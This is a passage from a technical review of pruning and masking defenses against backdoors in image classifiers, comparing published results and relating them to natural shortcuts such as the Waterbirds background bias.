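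With a budget of 0.1, the effect reversed. One step left the attack success rate at 65.2%, while ten steps brought it down to 0.9%. A defender who has no triggered images can't tell which situation applies. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a network with a known backdoor and then using them on the suspicious one, which works if the two backdoors behave alike.

The choice of layer also matters. When Wu and Wang deleted two of the 48 units in the convolutional layers of a small digit classifier, the attack success rate fell from 99.99% to 0.43% and clean accuracy barely changed. When they pruned only the later, fully connected layer, deleting 150 of its 512 units left the attack success rate at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 92.5%. So the same backdoor can be much harder to separate from the ordinary task in one part of a network than in another.

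For natural shortcuts, the first term of the objective may be a bigger problem than the choice of settings. It favors keeping any unit that improves accuracy on the defender's clean images, including units that detect water if those images show waterbirds on water.

### A sensitivity bound that needs no data

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, removed the need for clean images altogether. They reasoned that a small trigger can only change a network's answer if some channels respond very strongly to a small change in the image. Mathematicians measure this with the Lipschitz constant, which for a function $g$ is the smallest number $C$ such that

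$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le C\, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

If $C = 10$, for instance, changing the input by 1 can change the output by at most 10.

The exact constant of a channel deep inside a network is hard to compute, but its weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, with its own weights $w_k^{(l)}$,

$$\text{Lipschitz constant of channel } k \;\le\; \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

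Here $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$'s weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The bound multiplies the spectral norms of all earlier layers by the stretch of the channel itself. It requires that the nonlinear function between layers never enlarge the difference between two inputs, which is true of ReLU.

All channels in a layer have the same earlier layers, so the product is the same for each of them. To compare them, the defender only needs the last factor. Zheng and colleagues computed it as the spectral norm $\sigma_k$ of the channel's weights arranged as a matrix, which is a convenient approximation for convolutional layers. In a layer with $K$ channels, they deleted channel $k$ if

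$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\sigma_k-\mu)^2}$$

This common rule for outliers compares each value with $\mu + us$, where $\mu$ is the layer's mean and $s$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. The defender chooses $u$.

Zheng and colleagues planted a backdoor and measured each channel's trigger-activated change to show that the bound finds backdoor channels. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of those also had unusually high bounds. Dunnett and colleagues agree that the two measures are strongly correlated in plots of these results, but point out that most channels respond to the trigger to some degree. Any cutoff between "backdoor" and "clean" channels is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

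Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with $u = 3$, the average attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with $u = 5$, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. Zheng and colleagues report a lower average attack success rate than for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, but in three of the seven CIFAR-10 comparisons the figures for that defense are identical to those for another defense. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison isn't reliable.

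### What the outlier rule can't delete

An invented example shows what the rule depends on. A layer has 64 channels, of which 63 have a sensitivity of 1.0 and one, the trigger detector, has a sensitivity of 4.0. The mean is 67/64, or about 1.047, and the standard deviation is about 0.372. With $u = 3$, the threshold is

$$1.047 + 3 \times 0.372 \approx 2.16$$

The trigger detector is far above the threshold, so the defender deletes it and keeps everything else.

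Now spread the same excess sensitivity over more channels. The trigger detector had 3.0 more than the others, so let 16 channels have 3.0/16 more each, which puts them at 1.1875, while the other 48 stay at 1.0. The mean is still 1.047, but the standard deviation is only about 0.081, and the threshold becomes

$$1.047 + 3 \times 0.081 \approx 1.29$$

No channel exceeds it, and the defender deletes nothing.

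It might seem that the 16 channels escape because each of them is only slightly more sensitive than normal. But making them more sensitive wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would rise as well. Suppose a share $p$ of the channels all exceed the others by the same amount $d$. The threshold then lies $d\,(p + u\sqrt{p(1-p)})$ above the ordinary channels. The raised channels are above the threshold only if

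$$1 > p + u\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p < \frac{1}{1+u^2}$$

The limit does not depend on the amount $d$. With $u = 3$ it is a tenth of the layer, or six channels out of 64. If seven channels had a sensitivity of 100 and the other 57 stayed at 1, the threshold would be about 104.5 and the rule would keep all seven. Cantelli's inequality, a general result in statistics, gives the same limit for any pattern of values, so the rule with $u = 3$ can never delete more than a tenth of a layer in one pass. With $u = 5$ it can delete at most two channels out of 64. Zheng and colleagues found that a $u$ of about 9 worked best for one network design, but at that value the rule could never delete any channels from a layer of 64.

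The defender could choose a smaller $u$. In the second example, $u = 1$ gives a threshold of about 1.13 and removes all 16 channels. But the ordinary channels in that example have exactly equal sensitivities, which wouldn't happen in a real network. If a layer's sensitivities followed a bell curve, $u = 1$ would delete about 16% of its channels whether or not the network had a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues saw clean accuracy drop as they lowered $u$, and the network gave nonsensical answers when $u$ was near zero.

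The rule therefore works when a bad feature is concentrated in a few channels. A trigger that is the same small patch in every image may well be concentrated this way, although some backdoors spread over many units (see "Ranking units by their response to the trigger"). Natural shortcuts seem less likely to be. A network trained on Waterbirds could use some channels to detect the color of water, others to detect ripples, and others to detect a flat horizon or a lack of tree trunks. If these channels make up a quarter of the layer and respond about equally, they set the threshold for outliers, and the rule deletes nothing. Running it again wouldn't help because the threshold would stay the same.

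High sensitivity also doesn't mean a feature is invalid. The calculation doesn't use labels or images, so a channel that responds strongly to the shape of a beak would look just as suspicious as one that responds strongly to a sticker.

### Unlearning the task and recovering it

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, looked for backdoor units by damaging the network's ordinary abilities and watching how it recovered. The defender first continues training on her clean images, but adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the error instead of reducing it:

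$$\max_{\theta} L(\theta)$$

She stops when accuracy on those images is close to random guessing, which is 10% for ten classes. Since none of the images contain the trigger, the process mostly damages the units used for the ordinary task and leaves the trigger detectors largely intact. Li and colleagues found that the damaged network tends to assign all clean images to the attacker's class, so the defender also learns which class that is.

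In the second step she freezes the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and gives each channel a mask value, as in Adversarial Neuron Pruning. All values start at 1. She then adjusts only the mask to bring the error on the same images back down:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} L(m \odot \hat\theta)$$

Finally, she returns to the original, undamaged network and deletes the channels whose mask values fell toward zero during recovery.

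The mask can turn channels down but can't amplify them, which probably explains much of how the method works. Suppose the damaged network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 1 for "cat" and 3 for "airplane", the attacker's class, and that a single channel supplies the 3. The defender can't amplify the cat score because mask values can't exceed 1, but she can correct the answer by turning down the airplane channel. Li and colleagues instead describe the network as reusing its backdoor units to make up for lost features. Dunnett and colleagues note that the evidence for this mechanism is a set of activation maps, which Li and colleagues did not check across a wide range of settings.

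The two steps have to work at different levels of detail. Unlearning changes each weight separately, while recovery can only scale whole channels. If recovery could also change each weight, it would reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues tried all four combinations of per-weight and per-channel steps, and only per-weight unlearning followed by per-channel recovery erased the backdoor from the activation maps.

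With 500 clean images, the newer method reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left the average attack success rate at 14.3% and clean accuracy at 90.6%. The newer method also removed fewer units. Against a checkerboard trigger, it removed 41 and Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 94, and both brought the attack success rate below 1%.

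As the clean set grew to 5,000 images, clean accuracy after pruning fell from nearly 90% to below 30% in the worst cases. The problem was most serious for two attacks whose triggers, according to Li and colleagues, cover the whole image. They suggest that such triggers resemble ordinary features, so more unlearning leads the defender to prune useful units by accident. Backgrounds also cover most of an image, so pruning natural shortcuts in the same way may carry the same risk.

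Li and colleagues also mention that the backdoor units were harder to tell from clean ones when about 1% or less of the training images were poisoned. They add that the method failed on EfficientNet, a lightweight network design, where removing the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images too much.

### A trigger that collides with clean features

One of the 12 attacks was a feature-collision attack, which optimizes the backdoor's features inside the network to resemble those of clean images. Adversarial Neuron Pruning deleted 199 units against this attack, more than against any other, but the attack still succeeded 74.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 82.0%. After Fine-Pruning, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time.

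Li and colleagues speculate that tampering with the weights can't locate the backdoor units when the backdoor and the ordinary task share features and therefore units. They didn't test this directly, but the result fits their explanation, since a defender who can't separate backdoor units from useful ones would likely lose clean accuracy without removing the backdoor.

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced the same attack's success rate to 1.8%, with 90.9% clean accuracy. This is encouraging because it suggests that some backdoors appear entangled only under a particular selection rule. But the advantage was smaller on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left 17.2% attack success and 83.4% clean accuracy, compared with 42.7% and 53.0% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

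Li and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. In the first, they trained the backdoored network so that its activations resembled those of a clean network. In the second, they altered the units that their defense had identified and then retrained the network. After their defense, the first attack still succeeded 13.2% of the time and the second 18.1%. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the rates were 24.8% and 54.0%. Both defenses partly worked, but less well than against a simple checkerboard trigger, where less than 1% of attacks still succeeded.

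The feature-collision result may be better evidence about natural shortcuts than the usual sticker experiments, because features such as water may be entangled with useful ones even without an attacker. Adversarial Neuron Pruning could then cause the same two harms, lowering accuracy and leaving the shortcut in place.

### The gains in an independent comparison

All three groups reported a large improvement over Fine-Pruning in their own experiments. Each cell below gives the average clean accuracy, then the average attack success rate, both in percent.

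| Source | Images | Attacks | No defense | Fine-Pruning | New defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 94.0 / 97.6 | 92.0 / 21.3 | 92.5 / 1.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 94.0 / 98.7 | 90.8 / 39.3 | 93.4 / 2.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 7 | 63.4 / 97.5 | 59.0 / 47.2 | 62.4 / 1.9 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 93.5 / 96.3 | 85.8 / 56.5 | 92.2 / 5.0 |
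| Li and colleagues | ImageNet subset | 5 | 89.0 / 93.9 | 81.5 / 91.2 | 85.9 / 8.9 |

The Fine-Pruning column gives some reason for caution. All three groups tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 500 clean images, and four attacks appear in all three papers. The results differed widely for two of them. Against the blended attack, Fine-Pruning left a success rate of 65.4% in Wu and Wang's experiments, 3.2% in Zheng and colleagues', and 68.2% in Li and colleagues'. Against an attack that keeps all training labels correct, it left 3.4%, 93.2% and 24.4%, respectively. The defense was nominally the same each time, so the results must depend heavily on details of how each group trained its networks and applied the defense.

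Dunnett and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2024. They combined eight attacks with three image datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates to make 288 attack scenarios, and tested 16 defenses on them. For each scenario, they gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated the test with ten random selections of images, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

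None of the newer pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's median performance. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Channel Lipschitzness Pruning performed about as well as Fine-Pruning overall. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning preserved clean accuracy but had a high median attack success rate. Adversarial Neuron Pruning consistently did better than Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and Adversarial Weight Masking, two later mask-learning methods designed to improve on it.

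Although Fine-Pruning's median attack success rate was low, the attack still succeeded often in a sizable minority of scenarios. The same was true of Channel Lipschitzness Pruning. Most defenses gave widely varying results even against the simple patch trigger, the oldest attack in the comparison.

Part of the disagreement with the original papers probably comes from different settings. Dunnett and colleagues used $u = 3$ for Channel Lipschitzness Pruning on all three datasets, while Zheng and colleagues had used 5 on Tiny ImageNet. Dunnett and colleagues also kept the tampering budget for Adversarial Neuron Pruning at 0.4 throughout, while Wu and Wang had to lower it to 0.2 for a version of MobileNet, a compact network design. Dunnett and colleagues saw the attack success rate under this defense rise noticeably on MobileNet.

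A real defender can't see the attack success rate, which she would need to choose the right settings. Tests with fixed settings are therefore closer to her situation, and the 2024 results are probably a better guide than the table above to what she should expect. The defense's supporters could still argue that it should be tested with the right settings.

Dunnett and colleagues also measured whether the repaired networks classified triggered images correctly. This is a stricter test than a low attack success rate, because a network that no longer labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit" may still mislabel it as "warning". Most defenses recovered correct answers poorly or inconsistently, and only one of the original papers in the survey had measured recovery. The stricter test is the relevant one for natural shortcuts, since a waterbird on land counts toward worst-group accuracy only if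 the network identifies it correctly. Averages can also hide losses on single inputs or classes (see "What remains in a repaired network").

Pruning's one clear advantage was that it held up better than fine-tuning when clean images were scarce. But the only two defenses that improved on the 2018 methods were forms of fine-tuning, including the sharpness-aware method that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both reduced attack success more reliably than ordinary fine-tuning but lost more clean accuracy.

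Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the properties these defenses rely on, such as the link between sensitivity and response to the trigger, don't hold for all backdoors. They probably hold in the settings where researchers first observed them. It is therefore risky to assume that the same properties will identify natural shortcuts, which differ from planted triggers in more ways than backdoors differ from each other.

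### How researchers test defenses

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers used three datasets and one to three types of network.

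The attacks also covered a narrow range. The simple patch and the blended image were the most common, and the five most popular attacks by the reviewers' count all dated from 2021 or earlier. Most tests used visible triggers and wrong labels. Natural shortcuts usually come with correct labels, so the attacks most like them in this respect are among the least tested.

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they counted considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows how the defense works. The share was roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. These figures don't support the claim in their introduction that researchers almost never test defenses against such attackers. The other 42% is still a large gap, given how easily the pruning-aware attack of 2018 got around the dormancy rule. Abad and colleagues also point out that considering an adaptive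 attacker doesn't guarantee a demanding test.

This gap matters less for natural shortcuts because they involve no attacker. The narrow choice of images is a bigger concern. Small photographs with a patch in the corner are easy cases for pruning, since a few units may be enough to detect the patch.

Most of the papers also didn't discuss what the defense does to a network without a backdoor, although later papers do so more often. Someone pruning natural shortcuts would need to know this, because her network may never have been attacked and she would want to be sure that any change in its behavior comes from removing the shortcut.

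Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defenses themselves on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. Two defenses that kept clean accuracy high and attack success low on MNIST were much less effective on harder images. On ImageNet-1K, most defenses either left the backdoor working or destroyed the network's clean accuracy. Only META-SIFT, Zeng and colleagues' method for selecting clean examples from poisoned data, kept attack success at about 1% or less with clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The tests did not include Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning or Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, so they provide only indirect evidence of how those three would perform on larger images.

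## Ranking units by their response to the trigger

The rules described so far rely on indirect signs of a backdoor, such as inactivity on clean images or fragile weights, because the defender doesn't have the trigger. If she had it, she could add it to her images and see which units respond. Knowing the trigger is the best case for pruning. If pruning still fails, either she is ranking the units badly or the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same units.

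### Activations with and without the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a defense from 2019, begins by reconstructing the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign all her clean images to that class. The trigger is a small change with this effect, so the attacker's class should need a much smaller change than the others. She treats an unusually small change as the probable trigger.

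She can then use it to choose which units to prune. She runs the network on her $n$ clean images $x_i$ and on the same images with the trigger added, $x_i'$, and computes the difference between the two mean activations of each unit $j$:

$$d_j = \left|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_j(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_j(x_i') \,\right|$$

She deletes units in order of difference, largest first, until the trigger stops working. She can measure the attack success rate as she prunes, whereas with the dormancy rule she had to guess when the backdoor was gone.

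The difference rule also finds units that the dormancy rule misses. The unit in the earlier sunglasses example, with activations of 2 and 9, would have a difference of 7 and rank near the top. A unit that the trigger suppresses from 8 to 0 would rank higher, with a difference of 8.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested this ranking with the real trigger, as if the reconstruction had been perfect. The trigger was a four-pixel-wide white square in the corner of a 32-pixel-wide image. They trained DenseNet and VGG networks on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and German road signs. For DenseNet on road signs, pruning removed the backdoor completely and lowered clean accuracy by about 8%. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and for VGG on road signs, clean accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor disappeared.

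Nobody had tried to hide these backdoors from pruning, and the trigger was very simple. Each design succeeded on one dataset and failed on the other, so neither the design nor the images alone can explain the failures. Pruning may have failed because Tan and Shokri pruned only one hidden layer. Wu and Wang's digit classifier showed how much the choice of layer can matter.

Someone who has identified a natural shortcut is in the same position as a defender who knows the trigger. If she suspects the background in Waterbirds, she can paste the same bird onto water and onto land and compare the activations. If she suspects a watermark or a colored band-aid, she can add it to images that lack it. The comparison is less clean for backgrounds. A sticker covers only a small part of the image, but replacing a forest with a lake also removes the trees, so units that detect trees will show a large difference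 too.

### Trigger-activated change

Later work mostly uses a slightly different measure, the trigger-activated change, which Zheng and colleagues introduced along with their sensitivity bound. It compares each image with its own triggered version before averaging:

$$\text{TAC}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| a_j(x_i) - a_j(x_i') \big\|_2$$

For a channel, the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences between its two activation maps. Averaging the size of the change over images can give a different result from comparing the mean activations. If the trigger raises a unit's activation by 5 on half the images and lowers it by 5 on the other half, the difference between the means is zero, but the trigger-activated change is 5.

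Researchers normally use this measure to study backdoors they planted themselves, since computing it requires the trigger.

### Why a large change may not matter

Both measures record how much a unit responds to the trigger, but not how much the response affects the network's answer. In a ReLU network these can be very different. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and its constant by 10 divides its activation by exactly 10 on every input. If its outgoing weights are then multiplied by 10, the next layer receives the same numbers as before, because

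$$\frac{a_j}{10} \times 10\,w_{kj} = a_j\, w_{kj}$$

Every prediction stays the same, but the unit's difference is now a tenth of what it was. The invented example below compares a trigger detector with an ordinary unit that reacts slightly to the trigger.

| Unit | Clean activation | Triggered activation | Difference | Outgoing weight | Change passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger detector | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
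| Ordinary unit | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trigger detector after rescaling | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |

The rescaling doesn't change the network's behavior, but it makes the defender delete the ordinary unit first instead of the trigger detector. Tan and Shokri exploited this weakness in an adaptive attack. Pruning by activation difference then removed useful units and left the backdoor in place.

Units involved in a natural shortcut can differ in scale by accident, even though no attacker rescales them. Training usually penalizes large weights, which discourages extreme cases, but a unit with twice the activation difference of another still doesn't necessarily contribute twice as much to the shortcut.

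The same rescaling would lower the sensitivity that Zheng and colleagues' outlier rule computes for a channel, because the rule uses only the channel's incoming weights. It would not affect Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which changes each unit's weights in proportion to their size.

Multiplying the difference by the outgoing weight, as in the last column of the table, corrects for scale but still doesn't give the effect of deleting the unit. Suppose two trigger detectors each pass 18 to a later unit that needs only 10 to signal the attacker's class. Deleting either one leaves the backdoor working, so each looks harmless when tested alone, but deleting both removes it. A sticker may also strongly affect an edge detector that has no influence on the wrong answer. The only sure test is to delete units and measure what happens, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

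### Hidden triggers, prominent units

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) used trigger-activated change to examine 12 existing attacks. Two had visible triggers, a patch and a blended pattern. Most of the others hide the trigger from human viewers or make the network's internal features for triggered images resemble those for clean ones.

These precautions didn't hide the backdoor from someone who examined the units. In a late, 512-unit layer of ResNet-18, the backdoored networks had units whose trigger-activated changes were far above those in a clean network. Xu and Koffas zeroed every unit whose change exceeded a threshold, trying several thresholds. For each of the ten attacks whose results they report, at least one threshold gave a low attack success rate with high clean accuracy. They had access to the trigger when they chose the thresholds,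 so this isn't a usable defense, but it is good evidence that these ten backdoors were largely separable from the ordinary task.

Defenders without the trigger could often remove the backdoors too. Xu and Koffas tried Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning on all 12 attacks. For 11 of them, at least one defense brought the attack success rate below 7%, although in one case clean accuracy fell by 14 points. The exception was Narcissus, which leaves all training labels correct and still succeeded 49.2% of the time after the most effective of the four defenses.

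The visible triggers were harder to prune than many of the invisible ones. Averaged over the four defenses, the patch still succeeded 33.9% of the time and the blended pattern 39.7%, compared with 0.8%, 2.6% and 7.4% for three attacks with nearly invisible triggers. Xu and Koffas suspect that an attack that barely changes the image needs especially influential features in the network to work. If they are right, many natural shortcuts may be hard to prune because they are so prominent in the image. A lake that fills most of a photograph provides plenty of evidence, so the network can detect it without relying on a few very strong units.

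### A backdoor spread over many units

Xu and Koffas then tested a backdoor they had designed to be spread over many units instead of a few prominent ones. Without a defense, it performed much like the others, with 93.4% clean accuracy and a 98.0% attack success rate. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned.

| Defense | Average of the 12 attacks | Spread-out backdoor |
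|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 / 98.8 | 93.4 / 98.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.5 / 56.3 | 93.1 / 99.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 91.5 / 15.8 | 91.4 / 94.0 |
| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | 91.4 / 22.7 | 93.3 / 87.9 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 89.6 / 22.7 | 91.8 / 85.2 |

The result for Channel Lipschitzness Pruning fits the outlier example, since the rule can't delete channels when too many of them are equally suspicious. Xu and Koffas compared the weights before and after this defense. It had changed a few units in a network with the patch backdoor, but it couldn't find such units in the network with the spread-out backdoor.

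They also gave the defender the true trigger. As with the other attacks, they ranked units by trigger-activated change and deleted those with the highest values, but this time clean accuracy fell as they pruned. They report the loss as a curve over different thresholds rather than a single figure, and conclude that backdoor units are hard to separate from benign ones without harming the ordinary task.

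The rescaling example shows that Xu and Koffas go too far in calling trigger-activated change the strongest type of defense because it uses the exact trigger. Knowing the trigger is the best information a defender can have, but ranking units by how much they change is only one way to use it. Ranking them by their actual effect might have found units that were safer to delete. Differences in scale probably don't explain the whole result, though, because Adversarial Neuron Pruning isn't affected by rescaling and still left the attack success rate at 94.0%. Entanglement seems the more likely explanation.

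The backdoored network also lacked the fragility that Wu and Wang had found in such networks. In a test related to Wu and Wang's tampering, Xu and Koffas added noise to the units' weights and constants. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3% in the backdoored network and from 94.8% to 82.4% in a clean one. The backdoored network's attack success rate stayed above 96% at every noise level.

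Fine-tuning did no better than pruning overall. The spread-out backdoor's success rate averaged 93.4% after the five fine-tuning defenses and 91.7% after the four pruning defenses. Zhu and colleagues' sharpness-aware fine-tuning was the most effective of the five. It reduced the success rate of each of the 12 other attacks to 24% or less but left the spread-out backdoor at 80.1%. On a DenseNet, however, the same defense reduced the spread-out backdoor's success rate to 16.9% or 23.9%, depending on the version of the trigger, and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points.

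In an experiment closer to natural shortcuts, Xu and Koffas replaced the trigger with a small picture of an automobile and trained four versions of the backdoor, two with correct training labels and two with wrong ones. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning lowered the attack success rate by at most four points in any version. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning lowered it from between 75% and 100% to between 7% and 31%. So this pruning rule can also miss a trigger that is a recognizable object, but changing the weights weakened the backdoor much more than deleting units did.

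The contrast between ordinary and spread-out backdoors is also less clear on larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a newer network design, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning left six of eight ordinary attacks with success rates above 60%, including the patch at 64.9%. These six attacks weren't designed to spread over many units, but their backdoors may have done so anyway, or the pruning rule may not suit the newer network design. Ranking the units with the true trigger would help to decide which, but Xu and Koffas report that test only for CIFAR-10.

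In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in spiking networks, which signal in timed pulses. The networks had learned the backdoors from correctly labeled examples. Pruning failed to remove them, lowering attack success by between 0 and 28 points. They attribute this failure to the trigger being in units that also do normal work.

### Masks that keep shared units

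Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) assume in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that most units may serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Earlier mask-learning defenses give each channel one value, which in effect classifies it as clean or suspicious. Their method adds a second value that can mark a channel as shared. It also produces two pruned networks instead of one. Applying the mask should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, while applying its inverse should do the reverse.

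Each channel has a mask value $m$ and a sharing value $r$, both between 0 and 1. A steep S-shaped function first pushes $m$ toward 0 or 1:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(m - 0.5)}}$$

where a larger $c$ makes the function steeper. The channel's output is then multiplied by

$$\text{mask} = q + r(1-q), \qquad \text{inverse mask} = (1-q) + r\,q$$

If $r = 1$, both expressions equal 1, so the channel stays in both networks. If $r = 0$, it stays only in the repaired network when $q$ is near 1 and only in the backdoor network when $q$ is near 0. If the two networks couldn't share channels, the method would have to split the original network into two separate working networks, which is rarely possible without deleting most of each layer.

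The defender has only clean images, so she must create a substitute for the trigger. She first adjusts the mask values until, on clean images, the masked network agrees with the original and the inverse-masked network disagrees. The inverse-masked network then lacks the channels used only for the ordinary task. She next looks for small changes to each image that make the original and inverse-masked networks give the same wrong answer. These changes have to work through the backdoor channels or those the backdoor shares with the ordinary task. Finally, she adjusts the mask so that the repaired network classifies the altered images correctly while still meeting the earlier goals.

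Dunnett and colleagues checked whether the altered images resemble triggered ones. In most cases, the network assigned more of them to the attacker's class than chance would predict. The larger this share, the lower the attack success rate after pruning. This supports their account of the mechanism, but a defender couldn't run the same check because she doesn't know the attacker's class.

Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on the same 288 attack scenarios as in their 2024 comparison. Each cell below gives three medians: the loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate, and the shortfall in classifying triggered images correctly. The first and last are ratios. All three are multiplied by 100, and lower values are better.

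| Defense | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 3.2 / 29.5 / 66.5 | 6.2 / 6.0 / 56.1 | 0.4 / 12.4 / 36.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.0 / 51.4 / 65.8 | 0.0 / 25.2 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 16.7 / 56.9 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.0 / 71.1 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 89.6 |
| Invertible masks | 17.3 / 5.6 / 38.9 | 9.8 / 4.7 / 28.5 | 6.5 / 4.2 / 21.2 |
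| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 19.0 / 4.6 / 55.3 | 3.6 / 4.8 / 33.7 | 0.0 / 3.3 / 15.5 |

Invertible masks removed backdoors more reliably than the other pruning methods and restored more correct answers. They also lost the most clean accuracy of any pruning method tested, at every amount of data, though Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss marginal. With two images per class, the masks restored more correct answers than sharpness-aware fine-tuning and lost slightly less clean accuracy. With 100 images per class, fine-tuning was better on all three measures.

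The results also varied by attack. In a small trial on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the method cut the median success rates of two attacks to below 7%. A third attack, whose trigger differs from image to image, still succeeded 67% to 73% of the time.

The eight attacks in the main comparison didn't include the spread-out backdoor, which would have been a harder test of the sharing value. That value protects a shared channel from deletion but doesn't separate the channel's two functions. If a channel detects both water and the shape of a bird, it stays in the repaired network and still detects water. The method can therefore work even when the two tasks share many channels, as long as the backdoor also depends on some channels of its own. If the shortcut uses only shared channels, the method has nothing to delete.

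### Estimating the response without the trigger

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the trigger changes the units in the last layer before classification, instead of reconstructing what the trigger looks like. The trigger's effects in earlier layers must pass through this one, so a good estimate here is enough to predict the network's wrong answer.

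Let $h_i$ be the activations of this layer on clean image $i$, and let $v_c$ be the weights that turn them into a score for class $c$. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest single shift $s$ that would send every clean image to that class:

$$\min_{s}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (v_c - v_j)\cdot(h_i + s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and every other class } j$$

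The condition requires class $c$ to score at least as high as every other class when the constants are left out of the scores. This kind of problem has a single best solution, which standard software can find.

Suppose, for example, that there are two classes, cat and airplane, and two units. The airplane weights minus the cat weights are $(3, 1)$, and on the cat picture hardest to turn into an airplane, the airplane score is 6 below the cat score. The smallest shift that closes the gap is $(1.8, 0.6)$, since $3 \times 1.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 6$. The defender would estimate that the trigger raises the first unit by 1.8 and the second by 0.6.

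The estimate assumes that the trigger changes the units' outputs by the smallest shift that produces the attacker's class. Iwahana and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because attackers keep triggers small, and in their experiments the estimates correlated strongly with the true trigger-activated changes. But the smallest shift depends on the scale of the units. If the first unit's output were divided by 10 and its outgoing weights multiplied by 10, the true change would become $(0.18, 0.6)$, while the smallest shift would be about $(0.20, 0.007)$, so the defender would miss almost all of the second unit's response.

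She still has to find out which class the attacker chose, so she computes the length of the shift for every class and looks for an unusually short one. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the mean length in six backdoored networks, and no class in a clean network was more than 1.48 below it. Iwahana and colleagues set the threshold at 2. With ten classes, at most one class can fall beyond this threshold, for the reason given in the outlier example. They acknowledge that their method assumes a single poisoned class.

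This step would not help on Waterbirds, which has only two classes. Two unequal numbers are always exactly one standard deviation from their mean, so neither can be an outlier. Each class also has its own shortcut, water for one and land for the other. Someone who already knows the shortcut could skip this step and measure the shift directly.

Once she has the shift, the defender fine-tunes the network on each clean image twice, once unchanged and once with the shift added to the last layer's activations. The network is trained to give the correct label both times, so it learns not to change its answer when the backdoor's typical activation pattern appears.

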